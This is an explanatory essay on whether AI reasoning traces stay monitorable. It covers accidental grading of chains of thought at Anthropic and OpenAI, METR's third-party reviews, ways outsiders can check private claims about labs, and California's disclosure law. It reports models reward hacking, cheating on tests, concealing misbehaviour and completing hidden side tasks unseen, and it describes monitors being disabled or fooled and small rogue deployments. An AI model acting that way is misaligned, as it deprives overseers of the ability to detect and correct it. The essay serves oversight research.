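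Reading a model's reasoning is one of the best ways to catch it misbehaving. In March 2025, OpenAI reported in *CoT Monitoring* that it had used GPT-4o to read the chains of thought of a more advanced model during training. GPT-4o was very effective at spotting reward hacking (exploiting loopholes in how tasks are scored), and did much better than a monitor that saw only the advanced model's actions and outputs. METR later had an AI system review GPT-5's reasoning. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2025), this caught many cases of cheating and helped METR conclude that GPT-5 was unlikely to be underperforming on purpose.

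Both methods work only if the model writes down what it is doing. Suppose a model makes 100 attempts at a programming task and cheats in 25 of them, in ways the finished code doesn't reveal. In 20 of the 25, it mentions the trick in its reasoning. A grader that sees only the code rewards all 25. Training will therefore encourage cheating, but it won't particularly favour cheating without mentioning it. A monitor that reads the reasoning can still catch four-fifths of the cases.

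If the grader also reads the reasoning, it can penalize the 20 attempts that mention the trick, but it still rewards the five that use it without mentioning it. Training then makes both honest work and silent cheating more likely. The monitor raises fewer alarms, and the lab may think it has solved the problem when the remaining cheating is only harder to see.

Even a grader that isn't looking for misbehaviour can have this effect, if it simply prefers polite, confident prose.

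*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) helped make the absence of such training a standard premise of safety research. It describes chains of thought as not directly supervised in reinforcement learning, and gives this as a reason they may show an intention to misbehave. It also warns that this advantage may be fragile and recommends that developers consider how their decisions affect it. Its endorsers included Geoffrey Hinton, Ilya Sutskever and Samuel Bowman of Anthropic, and its two contact authors were Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni, whom OpenAI dismissed in 2026. These people were unusually well placed, but none of them could have inspected every grader at every lab.

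### What the labs said in 2025

When METR evaluated GPT-5 in the summer of 2025, it asked OpenAI to complete a new "assurance checklist" about how it had trained the model. OpenAI answered, among other things, that there had been "no direct training pressure on GPT-5 to hide or obfuscate misaligned reasoning" and that METR had no particular reason to expect GPT-5's reasoning to be less monitorable than METR would assume. METR said the answers increased its confidence that its results were not misleading.

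Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI had published nothing on the question. That autumn Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research publicly asked all the companies to say whether and how they trained against the chain of thought. He thought OpenAI was doing better than the others, although its assurances were too general for outsiders to reach their own conclusions. He found Anthropic's silence the most striking, because its system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5 was very thorough and had a section on whether the model's reasoning was faithful.

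Greenblatt took the silence as some evidence that Anthropic was training on the reasoning and didn't want to admit it. He added that the company might just not have addressed the subject yet, since labs keep quiet by default. That second possibility makes the evidence weak. If a lab that trains on the reasoning would stay silent 95% of the time, and a lab that doesn't would stay silent 70% of the time, the likelihood ratio is about 1.4. Someone who started out thinking there was a 30% chance that Anthropic was training on the reasoning should raise that to 37%.

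He wanted companies to face some pressure for withholding this kind of information, so they would have a reason to disclose it even when it made them look bad. He didn't think such training was necessarily harmful. A lab might find a version that caused little concealment, or decide the benefits outweighed the harm, but outsiders would need the details to judge. If a company couldn't publish the details without helping its competitors, it could show them to a body such as METR, which would publish its conclusions.

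A commenter objected that this arrangement could mislead people. A lab that invents a new safety technique has to do a lot of work to find out whether it also teaches the model to conceal its reasoning. Until someone does that work, the lab can truthfully say that it knows of no direct pressure to conceal. The commenter expected outsiders to read this as a promise that nothing in training rewarded or penalised the reasoning, when the lab might only mean that it hadn't copied one published experiment. The commenter also pointed out that nobody reading the second assurance could tell what METR would assume.

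The objection seems right about the wording. A lab that rewarded its model for reasoning politely could still deny any direct pressure to hide *misaligned* reasoning. The same sentence appeared in METR's report on a later model, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, in a table summarising OpenAI's assurances. One line of the table still referred to GPT-5's reasoning rather than the newer model's. METR said it had "not independently verified these statements" and was assuming them to be true, but a reader who saw only the sentence about training pressure could easily have taken it for METR's own finding.

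Anthropic responded to the criticism fairly quickly by addressing the question in its system card for Claude Haiku 4.5, and Greenblatt thanked the company for doing so. The card for the next model, Claude Opus 4.5, didn't mention the subject at first, which worried at least one reader. On 5 December 2025, Anthropic (2025) added a paragraph to that card saying it had continued its "practice of refraining from training on the model's chain of thought".

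Outsiders now had a statement they could cite, but they soon repeated it without citing it. In early 2026, a contributor to the forum thread *Are models like Opus 4.6 doing a similar thing to o1/o3* wrote that Anthropic had put some pressure on the reasoning of its older models but was "not doing that anymore". Another said this was their understanding too. Both added the sensible qualification that Anthropic trained its newer models partly on text from the older ones. This was an accurate summary of Anthropic's policy, but it did not fully describe Opus 4.6, the subject of the thread, because graders had read some of that model's reasoning.

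The argument in 2025 was mostly about whether the labs were being candid. Greenblatt considered that OpenAI might train on the reasoning in some way it thought harmless, might change its practice for later models, or might be lying. He didn't mention that OpenAI might train on the reasoning by accident and not notice.

### Anthropic's errors

In the first known case at Anthropic, the company exposed Claude Opus 4's reasoning to oversight during training. This doesn't seem to have been a programming error, and Redwood Research attributes it to unclear priorities about whether the company wanted to avoid such exposure. An employee who said at the time that Anthropic kept reasoning out of the grading might have been describing her own team's preference, because the company may have had no settled policy.

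Anthropic had a policy by the time of Opus 4.6, but a technical error violated it by exposing the reasoning in fewer than 0.01% of the training samples, most of them near the end of training. Anthropic disclosed this in the model's system card. Anyone at the company who knew about the error and its correction would have had good reason to think the problem was over.

But a much larger error remained. Anthropic disclosed it in April 2026, in an update on the risks of Claude Mythos Preview, the model it had decided not to release. A mistake in some environments had given the code that calculates rewards access to the chain of thought in about 8% of reinforcement learning episodes. In some cases that code included preference models, which score text by how much people would like it. The affected tasks were using a computer through its graphical interface, office work, and a small set of science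 and engineering problems. The mistake had also affected Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6.

Anthropic gives the 8% figure only for Mythos. Where it mentions the two other models, it says in a footnote that it removed some content to protect its intellectual property. Redwood Research later wrote that all three had their reasoning exposed in 8% of episodes. That may be true, since Redwood may know more than it published, but it doesn't follow from Anthropic's public text. Even careful readers working from a written source can widen a claim slightly when they repeat it.

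The 8% error would have been easy to find. If someone had picked 100 training episodes at random and read exactly what the grader received, the chance of seeing at least one exposed chain of thought would have been

*1 − 0.92¹⁰⁰ = 99.98%*

For an error affecting 0.01% of episodes, the same check would succeed only about 1% of the time, and a reader would need some 30,000 episodes for a 95% chance of catching it. For smaller errors, Redwood suggests an automatic test that changes the reasoning, leaves the rest of the attempt alone, and checks whether the score changes. It thinks Anthropic could have noticed the larger error with a few hours of one person's time and, in a couple of weeks, built a fairly reliable process for preventing such errors.

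Redwood describes its account of what went wrong inside Anthropic as wild speculation. It imagines many groups building environments in parallel, any of which could make the mistake, with nobody responsible for checking all of them. It also notes that an auditor would have needed to know that exposed reasoning counted as a fault. Anthropic did check its environments before training Mythos, and found and fixed many problems. But the checks it describes looked for rewards that a model could exploit, instructions that didn't match the rewards, and tasks that might encourage a model to seek power. An employee could truthfully have said that Anthropic inspected its environments carefully, and a listener could have wrongly concluded that the inspection would have caught this error.

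Anthropic doesn't know how much harm the error did. It says the error may plausibly have affected how well Mythos can reason without showing it, or keep a secret. In one test, SHADE-Arena, a model tries to complete a side task without a monitor noticing. Among attempts with long chains of thought, the success rate rose from about 0% for earlier models to about 3.8% for Mythos. The error could have contributed, but so could Mythos's greater general ability, and Anthropic doesn't attribute the rise to either. In another test, Anthropic replaced Mythos's reasoning on maths problems with a paraphrase, and its performance didn't suffer. This suggests that Mythos wasn't hiding information in its choice of words, at least in maths.

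Correcting the code wouldn't remove all the effects of past pressure on the reasoning. Anthropic mentions a second exception to its policy, this one without reinforcement learning. It fine-tuned Mythos on some transcripts from earlier models after filtering them with programs that had access to the reasoning. If such a filter removes transcripts with worrying thoughts, the new model learns to imitate examples without them. Anthropic also starts each model's training with reasoning from its predecessors, going back to models that did have an incentive to keep harmful content out of their reasoning. Someone who says today that "we don't train on the chain of thought" may be right about every grader and still give a listener too much confidence in what the model writes.

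Greenblatt thinks these accidents explain only a fairly small part of how Anthropic's models reason. He guesses that the models write down less of their thinking than OpenAI's do, largely because they don't distinguish sharply between the reasoning and the answer. They sometimes think in the answer itself, where graders can see and reward it, and the habits carry over to the reasoning.

Anthropic relied on other evidence for its main safety claims about Mythos and said that monitoring a model's reasoning was not a reliable way to detect harmful intentions in general. Redwood accepts that the company probably takes more care over the protections it relies on more heavily. But it argues that a lab should be able to carry out its own training plan, and that similar mistakes could be disastrous with more dangerous models.

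### What Redwood had heard about OpenAI

In its post on these errors, Redwood credited OpenAI with "seemingly succeeding" where Anthropic had failed, partly because it had heard about efforts by OpenAI staff. Redwood also noted that OpenAI's models seemed quite willing to write down an intention to misbehave, citing examples from o3, a model released in 2025.

OpenAI disclosed its own accidental grading in early May 2026, about a month after Anthropic's update. The review by Redwood Research lists GPT-5.4 Instant as an affected model, along with GPT-5.4 Thinking (1.5% of attempts). Neither is GPT-5, so these two cases don't show that OpenAI's 2025 assurance to METR was false.

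The efforts Redwood had heard about may well have been real. OpenAI found the errors because it had built a system to detect this kind of training automatically and had run it on past training runs. Building that system may even have been one of those efforts. But Redwood's readers wanted to know whether the efforts had worked, and its sources had only given evidence that they were being made.

Suppose a reader began 70% sure that no grader at OpenAI had read the reasoning. If that was true, the chance of hearing that staff were working hard might be 90%. If a few graders had read it by accident, the chance might be 80%, since staff would be working almost as hard. The likelihood ratio is 1.125, so the reader should go from 70% to 72%. By contrast, suppose an equally honest colleague reports that a scan of every training run found nothing, and that such a scan detects 90% of errors. Assuming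 the scan raises no false alarms, the ratio is 10 and the reader should go from 70% to 96%.

Redwood's examples from o3 had a different weakness. They came from an older model than the ones OpenAI named, and a model can still describe its plans openly after a small amount of accidental training. The examples were better evidence that OpenAI's models remained easy to monitor than that no grader had read the models' reasoning.

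Redwood had at least worded the claim carefully, using "seemingly" and "heard" to show that it hadn't confirmed it. A reader who dropped both words would have come away with a false claim that seemed to have Redwood's backing.

Asking more people wouldn't necessarily have helped. The earlier calculation about janus's listeners assumed that some of them knew how OpenAI had trained the model and might object to a false claim. But before OpenAI ran its scan, possibly nobody there knew about the errors. If so, no employee could have corrected the claim, and even if a hundred had agreed with it when asked directly, it would have been no more likely to be true.

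### How much damage the accident did

OpenAI's main reassurance was that its monitorability score for the affected models stayed fairly constant. OpenAI also repeated the training for GPT-5.4 Instant and found that the score was unaffected. It didn't do this for GPT-5.4 Thinking, so the evidence for that model is weaker.

OpenAI also ran experiments to see how much training pressure it takes to change the reasoning. In all but one, the pressure affected more samples than it had in any of the released models, and the properties OpenAI measured still didn't change much. But those properties didn't include the rare, alarming statements that worried Redwood's reviewer. He thought there was roughly a 3% chance that the accident had taught the models to stop mentioning power-seeking goals or something similarly worrying.

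Even then, people could probably catch such a model taking a harmful action, because it would need to reason about the action while taking it. The greater loss might be that OpenAI would miss an early sign that the model had bad goals, and might pass the problem on by training later models on its outputs.

The figures of 8% for Anthropic and 1.5% for OpenAI don't show whose accident was worse, because neither company has said how many episodes its training involved, and 1.5% of a very large run can be more than 8% of a smaller one. The effect also depends on whether the graders took the reasoning into account. A program that only checks whether a number is correct will give the same score whatever the model wrote beforehand.

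The reviewer warned activists and lab staff against focusing too much on this one mistake. Training that rewards only answers can still change how a model reasons, and a model can inherit bad habits from its predecessors. He thought it very plausible that either effect was larger than the effect of OpenAI's small amount of accidental grading. If so, a model's reasoning might not be honest even if no lab ever trained on it.

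### Using the premise in a paper

Some papers need only a weak form of the premise. If an author wants to show that a model trained without pressure on its reasoning is easier to monitor, it doesn't matter much that two labs made mistakes. An author who wants to rely on the reasoning of a particular released model needs to know what happened to that model. For a general statement, something like this would be accurate:

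OpenAI and Anthropic say they aim to avoid training on the chain of thought. Both have reported errors that let graders see some of it, in about 8% of reinforcement learning episodes for Claude Mythos Preview and 1.5% of attempts for GPT-5.4 Thinking. We do not know whether these errors changed either model's reasoning.

The researcher should also reconsider the sentence he drafted about his friend, which said that the grader "received only the model's final answer" and that she had first-hand knowledge. She had read the grader's code, but different code controls what the grader receives. If she hasn't looked at that code or at the stored inputs from training, he should write that the lab *designed* the grader to receive only final answers. He could also ask her whether anyone has checked the grader's inputs for the model the lab released. If she doesn't know, that is worth recording too.

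### What the labs say now

OpenAI's public statements since then mix aims, rules and tests. On its alignment blog, it says it aims "to avoid applying strong optimization pressure directly to chains-of-thought". Neither a small accident nor indirect pressure from training on answers would contradict that statement. OpenAI also promises to publish monitorability results in the system cards of future frontier reasoning models, as long as this kind of monitoring remains an important part of its safety strategy. It has added results to the cards of several earlier models.

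On 29 September 2026, OpenAI proposed a more specific rule. Its new guidelines for reinforcement learning say automated graders should not be able to see a model's step-by-step reasoning, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*. This is stricter than telling graders to ignore the reasoning, because text a grader never receives can't affect its output. OpenAI said the guidelines reflect what it has learned so far and expects to change them. They are good evidence of what OpenAI thinks labs should do, but they don't show that every grader at OpenAI now works that way.

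The system card for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's latest flagship model, reports "a substantial decrease in chain-of-thought monitorability compared to previous models", according to Gizmodo. In its safety overview, OpenAI says that models of this class could evade its monitors under adversarial conditions, mostly tests in which it told the model to try. It has seen no sign of Astra hiding reasoning inside ordinary, unrelated text, and it thinks the risk may largely be limited to tasks that need less reasoning. Overall, it found Astra less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model, to violate security and safety restrictions.

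The decrease does not prove that graders had been reading Astra's reasoning. Earlier research by OpenAI found that a small model that thinks for longer can match a larger one and be easier to monitor, so size alone might explain some of the change. A lab could follow the rule about graders perfectly and still end up with a model whose reasoning reveals less.

OpenAI calls preserving monitorability a core goal of its research. In *Managing frontier AI risk* (18 November 2026), the company says it now evaluates monitorability during training and before it deploys a model. These tests can reveal a loss of monitorability even when nobody at the company knows what caused it. They can still miss the disappearance of a rare kind of statement from the reasoning, as the reviewer's 3% scenario shows.

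Anthropic's April update also separates what the company intended from what happened. It says the company *attempted* to avoid direct influences on the reasoning during reinforcement learning, then describes the error. This is more useful to a researcher than the unqualified statement in the Opus 4.5 card, although that statement may well have been true, since none of the errors described here involved Opus 4.5.

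Outside evaluators still rely on the premise. About seven weeks after OpenAI's disclosure, METR (2026) published its evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, having had full access to the model's reasoning. Sol cheated on METR's tests more often than any other public model evaluated with the same setup, and OpenAI had shared incidents in which Sol concealed misbehaviour. METR found this partly reassuring, because if OpenAI could detect such obvious faults, it would probably also detect worse ones, such as systematic attempts to gain power. METR listed "refraining from training against the chain of thought" among the practices that led it to this view.

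That is a fair description of OpenAI's policy, and the new detection system gives some reason to expect that the code now follows it. But METR's argument depends on what the code did when OpenAI trained Sol. If graders had been penalising worrying thoughts, the faults that remained visible would be much weaker evidence about the hidden ones. METR recognised a similar danger with future models. If they misbehave much less in tests, it will be hard to tell whether they have improved or learned to evade the monitors. METR says a traditional evaluation before release cannot settle this, because doing so would take deep access to the lab's internal systems.

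## Ways to turn private knowledge into evidence others can check

Very few researchers will get the deep access to a lab's systems that METR thinks future evaluations need. But a researcher who hears a remark about a lab at dinner can still do a good deal to turn it into evidence others can check. The approaches range from one that requires some extra computing but no permission to one that requires months of work and a signed agreement with the lab.

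### Conditional results

When a paper's result depends on a private claim about a lab, readers need to know what happens to the result if the claim is false. The researcher should therefore run the experiment both with and without the claimed condition.

Suppose he trains four copies of a small open model on programming tasks that they can pass by cheating. For each copy, he lets the grader see the reasoning in a different share of the training episodes. He then measures how much of each copy's cheating a monitor catches by reading the reasoning.

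| Episodes in which the grader sees the reasoning | Cheating the monitor catches |
|---|---|
| 0% | 80% |
| 2% | 79% |
| 10% | 64% |
| 100% | 25% |

These figures are invented, but a real table like this would help readers however the lab trains its model. If the friend is right, they can use the first row. If a coding error exposed the reasoning in 8% of episodes, as happened at Anthropic, they can look near the third. The results would still hold if the friend turned out to be wrong, and the paper wouldn't need to mention her.

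He shouldn't combine the rows into one number. If he is 63% sure of the first row and treats the last as the only alternative, the average is 0.63 × 80% + 0.37 × 25%, or about 60%. No lab in either situation would get 60%, and someone deciding how much to rely on a monitor needs to know that it might catch only 25%.

METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) lists ten assumptions that METR expected its verdict to depend on. METR asked Anthropic to confirm each one, including that the chain of thought "was not directly optimized to be legible, understandable, or approved by humans". METR couldn't publish Anthropic's answers, but readers can see from the list which facts could overturn the verdict, and other researchers can ask other labs the same questions.

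A paper becomes less useful as its conclusion depends on more conditions. If the conclusion requires three things to be true of a lab, and each independently has a 60% chance, there is only a 22% chance that all three are true. The researcher's table also covers only the kind of pressure he thought to vary, so it wouldn't help with a model that learned bad behavior from its predecessor's outputs. A very large model may also respond differently from a small one. He could train copies at two sizes to see whether the figures change, but he couldn't afford to train one at the size that matters most.

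### Predictions that outsiders can test

Some private claims imply that a publicly available model will behave in a particular way. Suppose the friend adds that, for programming problems, her lab's grader ran only tests that the model could see. A model trained that way can score well with code that passes those tests but ignores the rest of the task, so it should write such code more often than a model whose grader kept some tests hidden.

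To measure how much more often a model disobeys instructions after training with visible tests, the researcher writes tasks whose visible tests contradict the instructions, so code can pass the tests only by disobeying the instructions. He trains two copies of an open-weight model, one with visible tests and one with the other kind of grader. The first disobeys in 40% of the tasks and the second in 20%. He publishes his prediction before buying access to the lab's model. He then gives that model 50 tasks, and it disobeys in 18 of them (36%).

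If each task is independent, the likelihood ratio in favour of the friend's claim is

*(0.4/0.2)¹⁸ × (0.6/0.8)³² = 26*

A reader who gives the friend's claim no weight and starts at 30% should now be 92% sure. If the model had disobeyed in 15 tasks instead of 18, the likelihood ratio would have been 1.4 and the reader would be at 37%. Fifty tasks are too few when a difference of three changes the result this much, and running more would cost little.

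The calculation assumes that the lab's model would behave like one of the small copies. A more capable model might find more loopholes no matter how its lab trained it. If the lab's model would have disobeyed in 35% of tasks even after training on hidden tests, the ratio falls to 0.85, and the same 18 cases count slightly against the claim. Testing several other models whose developers have described their graders would show how much the rate varies for other reasons.

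The friend's original remark is harder to test because its effects appear mainly in the model's reasoning, which labs often hide. When Anthropic tested four OpenAI models in mid-2025, it couldn't use evaluations that depend on a model's private reasoning, and it had to leave out the flagship o3-pro because Anthropic's tools didn't work with that model's interface. It settled for broad impressions instead of precise comparisons. A university researcher would probably have no better access to a closed model.

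### A statement on the record

The researcher could also ask the lab publicly, as Ryan Greenblatt did when he asked the companies whether they trained on the chain of thought. Anyone can cite a public answer and hold the lab to it, and no friend at the lab has to take a risk.

Companies often answer a question only as precisely as it was asked. The OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0*, an international questionnaire, includes a question about the practices a company uses to identify risks throughout the life of its systems. OpenAI replied that it uses "a multi-faceted approach" and "a combination of methods", which no later discovery about its training could contradict.

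The same company disclosed more in a multiple-choice survey. In Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses* (2025), OpenAI agreed that outside evaluators may publish without its approval once a model is released. It explained in a comment that this applies only to tests run on the released model. Results from pre-release testing are covered by a confidentiality agreement or need approval, and OpenAI has the final say over what goes into its system cards. Comments like these are more useful than the ticked boxes, so a survey should leave room for them.

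Companies can also answer the same question in ways that nobody can compare. *Frontier AI models are already misbehaving*, from the newsletter secureainow, quotes three companies on how much they use AI internally. Anthropic reported that AI writes "a large percentage" of its code. Google reported that its staff use AI in almost all work that involves writing code, and OpenAI reported that AI assistance is "embedded" in its daily research.

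For the grader, the researcher could write:

> For each model you released in 2026, did any grader receive any part of the chain of thought during reinforcement learning, and if so, in what share of episodes? Has anyone checked the graders' stored inputs, and if so, how?

The last question is there because a lab's code can differ from its policy. He should send the same letter to every frontier lab, so that it doesn't point to his friend's lab. Writing it takes an afternoon, but he may wait months for a reply or never get one. A lab can also give an honest answer that is wrong, and nobody will discover the error unless someone presses for details.

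### Interviews with a rule for choosing people

Talking to many employees can produce better evidence than talking to one, provided the researcher decides in advance whom to approach and what to ask.

In 2024, the company Gladstone AI finished a study of AI's national security risks for the US State Department. Its staff spoke to more than 200 experts, including employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Anthropic. *Employees at Top AI Labs Fear Safety Is an Afterthought* (Perrigo, 2024) reports that Gladstone published some of the employees' concerns without naming the people or their companies. One employee worried that their lab couldn't contain a very capable system. Someone with "direct knowledge" of one lab judged that the lab was gaming safety tests.

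These allegations are serious, but readers can do little with them. The 200 included people outside the labs, so the number doesn't show how many insiders shared any particular concern. Gladstone wrote that "many" technical staff privately thought their labs' security was inadequate, but "many" could mean ten people or a hundred. Its chief executive, Jeremie Harris, said the company had served as a "de-facto clearing house" for researchers who weren't convinced that their organisations would avoid catastrophe. That role may have brought in testimony nobody else could get, but it also gave worried employees more reason to take part than contented ones. The four companies didn't immediately respond to Perrigo, and because no lab was named, each could assume that the worst complaints were about a rival.

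The safety research organisation FAR AI published a much smaller study, *Big Picture AI Safety*, based on 17 interviews between March 2023 and February 2024. Its author printed the questions and quoted many participants by name. Seven participants expected the first human-level AI to resemble today's language models, and four expected something quite different. The author warns that the others may not have discussed the point.

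Much of the criticism of this study comes from its author. The questions changed during the study. Selection favoured senior people with varied opinions, but also people who were easy to reach, and all the participants took the risk of an existential catastrophe seriously. Nobody from MIRI, an influential older safety organisation, was available, although several participants criticised it. A few participants objected to the project itself because they thought the field already spends too much time on how its work is supposed to help. Readers can correct for most of these weaknesses because the author disclosed them. But the participants were giving opinions about the future, which they could do under their own names, while a lab employee usually can't describe a grader under theirs.

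A more recent study reached more people by using a survey instead of interviews. Between February and April 2026, METR surveyed 349 technical researchers, engineers and managers about their use of AI tools. According to the summary in Backlist's *METR’s first Frontier Risk Report*, respondents estimated on average that AI made their work 1.6 to 2.1 times as valuable. A sample of that size reduces the influence of a few unusual people, but it can't correct a mistake that most respondents share. The figure reflects their beliefs about their own output, which is hard for anyone to judge.

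To answer the question about graders, the researcher could list everyone whose public profile says they work on reinforcement learning at a frontier lab, pick 60 at random and ask each the same questions. Random selection only helps if enough of them reply. Suppose 30 work with graders that see only answers, and 40% of them agree to talk. The other 30 work with graders that also see the reasoning, which is less flattering, and only 10% of them agree. He would interview 12 people from the first group and three from the second, so 80% of his sample would describe answer-only grading when the true share is 50%.

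He should therefore publish how many people he approached and how many refused. He should also ask how each person knows what they claim, and count separately those who have looked at the graders' inputs. The quotations have to leave out details that would identify a speaker. If the participants agree, he could let one colleague, bound to secrecy, check a few of the recordings to show that he hasn't invented the interviews.

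### What METR saw at Anthropic

In a third-party review, an outside body examines a lab's confidential evidence and publishes its judgement. METR's October 2025 review of a report by Anthropic is a detailed example. Anthropic argued in the report that Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 posed a very low but not negligible risk of *sabotage*. It defined sabotage as misaligned actions that a model takes on its own and that contribute significantly to a later catastrophe.

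METR began its formal review on 20 August 2025 and published it ten weeks later. It read the unredacted report, a draft critique by Anthropic's own stress-testing team, unredacted samples from earlier tests of the models' behaviour, and internal evidence that Opus 4 had not crossed one of Anthropic's danger thresholds. METR also asked further questions in writing and on calls. It couldn't verify everything, and had to rely on Anthropic's estimates of the difference in computing between successive models, adjusted for better algorithms.

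Anthropic also asked METR to comment publicly on what Anthropic had cut. The cuts covered details of how Anthropic filters its data and trains its models, how its models differ, and how its internal research is going. METR compared the redacted and unredacted versions and reported that the cuts were small, clearly marked and justified on balance. It also got Anthropic to tell readers more about some of the missing evidence. METR's check of the cuts was enough to make the review useful, because ordinary readers can't tell whether a redaction hides a trade secret or an embarrassing result.

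METR's questions about the chain of thought are the part closest to the dinner remark. Anthropic first answered that training had put a negligible amount of pressure on it. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated, found that the amount might not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report. METR could then tell the public that there had been pressure to hide misaligned reasoning "to a limited extent", although Anthropic's answers stayed private. If Anthropic had published its first answer without METR's follow-up, outsiders would have had a citable statement that was probably wrong.

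METR also wanted to check the company's answers with employees who hadn't seen them. Anthropic asked for volunteers on Slack, but METR had interviewed only one by the time it published. METR noticed no substantial inconsistencies, though one interview is weak evidence that the answers were accurate.

METR agreed with Anthropic's main conclusion but raised three significant objections:

- A model might learn to hide bad goals without ever writing about them, so a clean chain of thought was less reassuring than Anthropic claimed.
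- A model might recognise that it was being tested without any visible reasoning, which would make its good behaviour in tests less informative.
- Anthropic hadn't explained how it judged the difficulty of sabotaging its safety research or poisoning a later model's training data.

An earlier draft of the review had six significant objections and 17 minor ones, while the final version had nine minor ones. Anthropic had fixed many of the problems between drafts, so the review also improved the report.

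Under its confidentiality agreement with METR, Anthropic read METR's text before publication. METR says Anthropic changed nothing, and that both sides understood that Anthropic was checking for leaks of confidential information, not reviewing METR's conclusions. That understanding was informal, so METR's freedom to disagree at this stage depended partly on Anthropic's goodwill.

The number of redactions can also understate how much secrecy a review involves. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* covers an Anthropic report from February 2026. METR notes that Anthropic didn't ask it to comment on any specific redactions. But the report relied substantially on evidence that the public can't see, and METR asked more than two dozen questions about it.

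### One report on four companies

METR announced in its *November 2025 progress report* that it wanted to assess whole companies at regular intervals, instead of one model at a time. For its first Frontier Risk Report, published in May 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models and to information about how the companies used them.

METR concluded that AI agents inside these companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission, but thought they couldn't hide a large one from an active investigation. The evidence included incidents that the companies had reported to METR in private. A METR researcher also worked inside Anthropic for three weeks, playing a misbehaving model, and disabled or fooled the company's monitors with modest effort. The monitors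 would have caught the researcher almost immediately if they had also covered the researcher's notes, which stood in for a model's reasoning.

METR wrote a private report for each company. Each company then approved which of its non-public evidence could appear in the public report, but had no editorial control. A company therefore couldn't rewrite an unwelcome conclusion, though it could withhold evidence that supported it. METR's lawyers, Neal & Leroy (2026), helped negotiate the agreements, and few university groups could afford such help.

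METR's report covers February and March 2026. Its evidence that monitoring would work included the companies' statements that they had not *intentionally* trained their models' reasoning to look legible. In April and May, Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed that they had accidentally given some of their graders access to the reasoning. The statements were still accurate, but a reader who overlooked "intentionally" would have believed something false, even though a careful reviewer had examined all four companies.

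### Whether trust moves to the reviewer

Readers of a third-party review by METR can't see most of what METR saw, so they still have to trust its competence and honesty, and trust the company to have shown it the right documents. But they no longer depend only on a party that profits from a favourable verdict, and they can compare METR's judgements across many reviews, which they can't do with an unnamed friend's private remarks.

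A favourable review of a lab's safety case gets most of its value as evidence from the reviewer's right to publish an unfavourable one. Suppose a reviewer endorses sound safety cases 90% of the time and unsound ones 30% of the time. An endorsement then has a likelihood ratio of 3 and should raise a reader's confidence that the case is sound from 50% to 75%. Now suppose the lab could hire three such independent reviewers and publish only a favourable verdict. The chance of at least one endorsement is 99.9% for a sound case and 66% for an unsound one, so the likelihood ratio falls to 1.5 and the reader's confidence should rise only to 60%.

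METR has several safeguards. It accepts no payment for risk assessments, according to its *Featured Research* page, although companies give it free access and tokens. It lists its reviews publicly and tries to mark which of their conclusions rest on evidence that readers can't see. Reviewers can also decline to give a verdict. Apollo Research, another evaluator, "declined to provide any formal assessment" of Claude Opus 4.6, according to its *Scheming research* page.

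These safeguards don't make METR fully independent, because a company that dislikes its conclusions can refuse access next time. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) describes a lopsided balance of power between evaluators and labs. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research told NPR that it is also very difficult to generalize from test results to other settings, and more independence wouldn't solve that. Holding confidential material is also risky. METR's *Updates* page reports two security incidents in 2026, including the theft of a key for using public models, though METR believes the attackers didn't access anything sensitive.

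The pool of experts is small too. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a report on California's AI law, discloses that one co-author now works for the state office that receives reports under the law, another for Anthropic, and an adviser for OpenAI. This shows how hard it is to find knowledgeable reviewers who will never want a job at a lab, though it doesn't discredit the report.

### What California's law has produced

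Labs can refuse a review by METR, but since 1 January 2026 California's SB 53 has legally required disclosures from them. According to National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026), the largest developers must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and update it every year. Before releasing a new frontier model, they must also publish a report on its capabilities, its limits and the results of safety assessments. Developers must report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger. A large developer that breaks these rules, or makes a materially false statement about its compliance, can be fined up to $1 million per violation.

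This has given outsiders named, dated documents, with a penalty for some kinds of lie. But large developers also file summaries of risks from internal use every three months, and these are confidential, according to Mondaq's *How GCs Can Get Ahead Of California's Transparency In Frontier Artificial Intelligence*. For that information, the public has to trust the state office much as it trusts METR. None of these duties specifically requires a lab to disclose what its graders read.

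In November 2026, Ziosi and colleagues still listed basic questions for California, including which companies the law should cover, how detailed the frameworks should be and how officials should sort incident reports. They called the law a critical first step and noted that New York and Illinois had followed its example. They also thought the state needed to make sure companies report enough about serious incidents.

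SB 53 doesn't require outside audits. Its sponsor, Scott Wiener, had included them in an earlier bill (Broadband Breakfast, *Author of California AI Legislation Calls Trump Executive Order 'Outrageous'*, 2026), but the governor vetoed it. In September 2026, the governor signed two laws that revive part of the idea. According to CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments*, one sets up a framework for independent audits of whether AI systems comply with state law, and the other creates a register of auditors with standards for their independence. The laws are too new for outsiders to have learned much about any lab from them.

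California may get more information through the courts. It sued OpenAI in November 2026. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that the Attorney General called the attack on Hugging Face one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control". That number is an allegation, but a lawsuit can force a company to hand over internal records, some of which may become public.

### What the embedded evaluators can publish

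In an essay in September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to bring independent evaluators into the company with access like an employee's. Sam Altman responded on 12 September with the same pledge for OpenAI. Later that month, both companies and four others signed a voluntary accord at the White House that included working with an outside auditor or evaluator.

Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic's first choice of embedded evaluator was Accenture, a consulting firm that it pays directly and with which it already ran a joint business group. The choice was awkward because a group of evaluators had argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the labs they assess.

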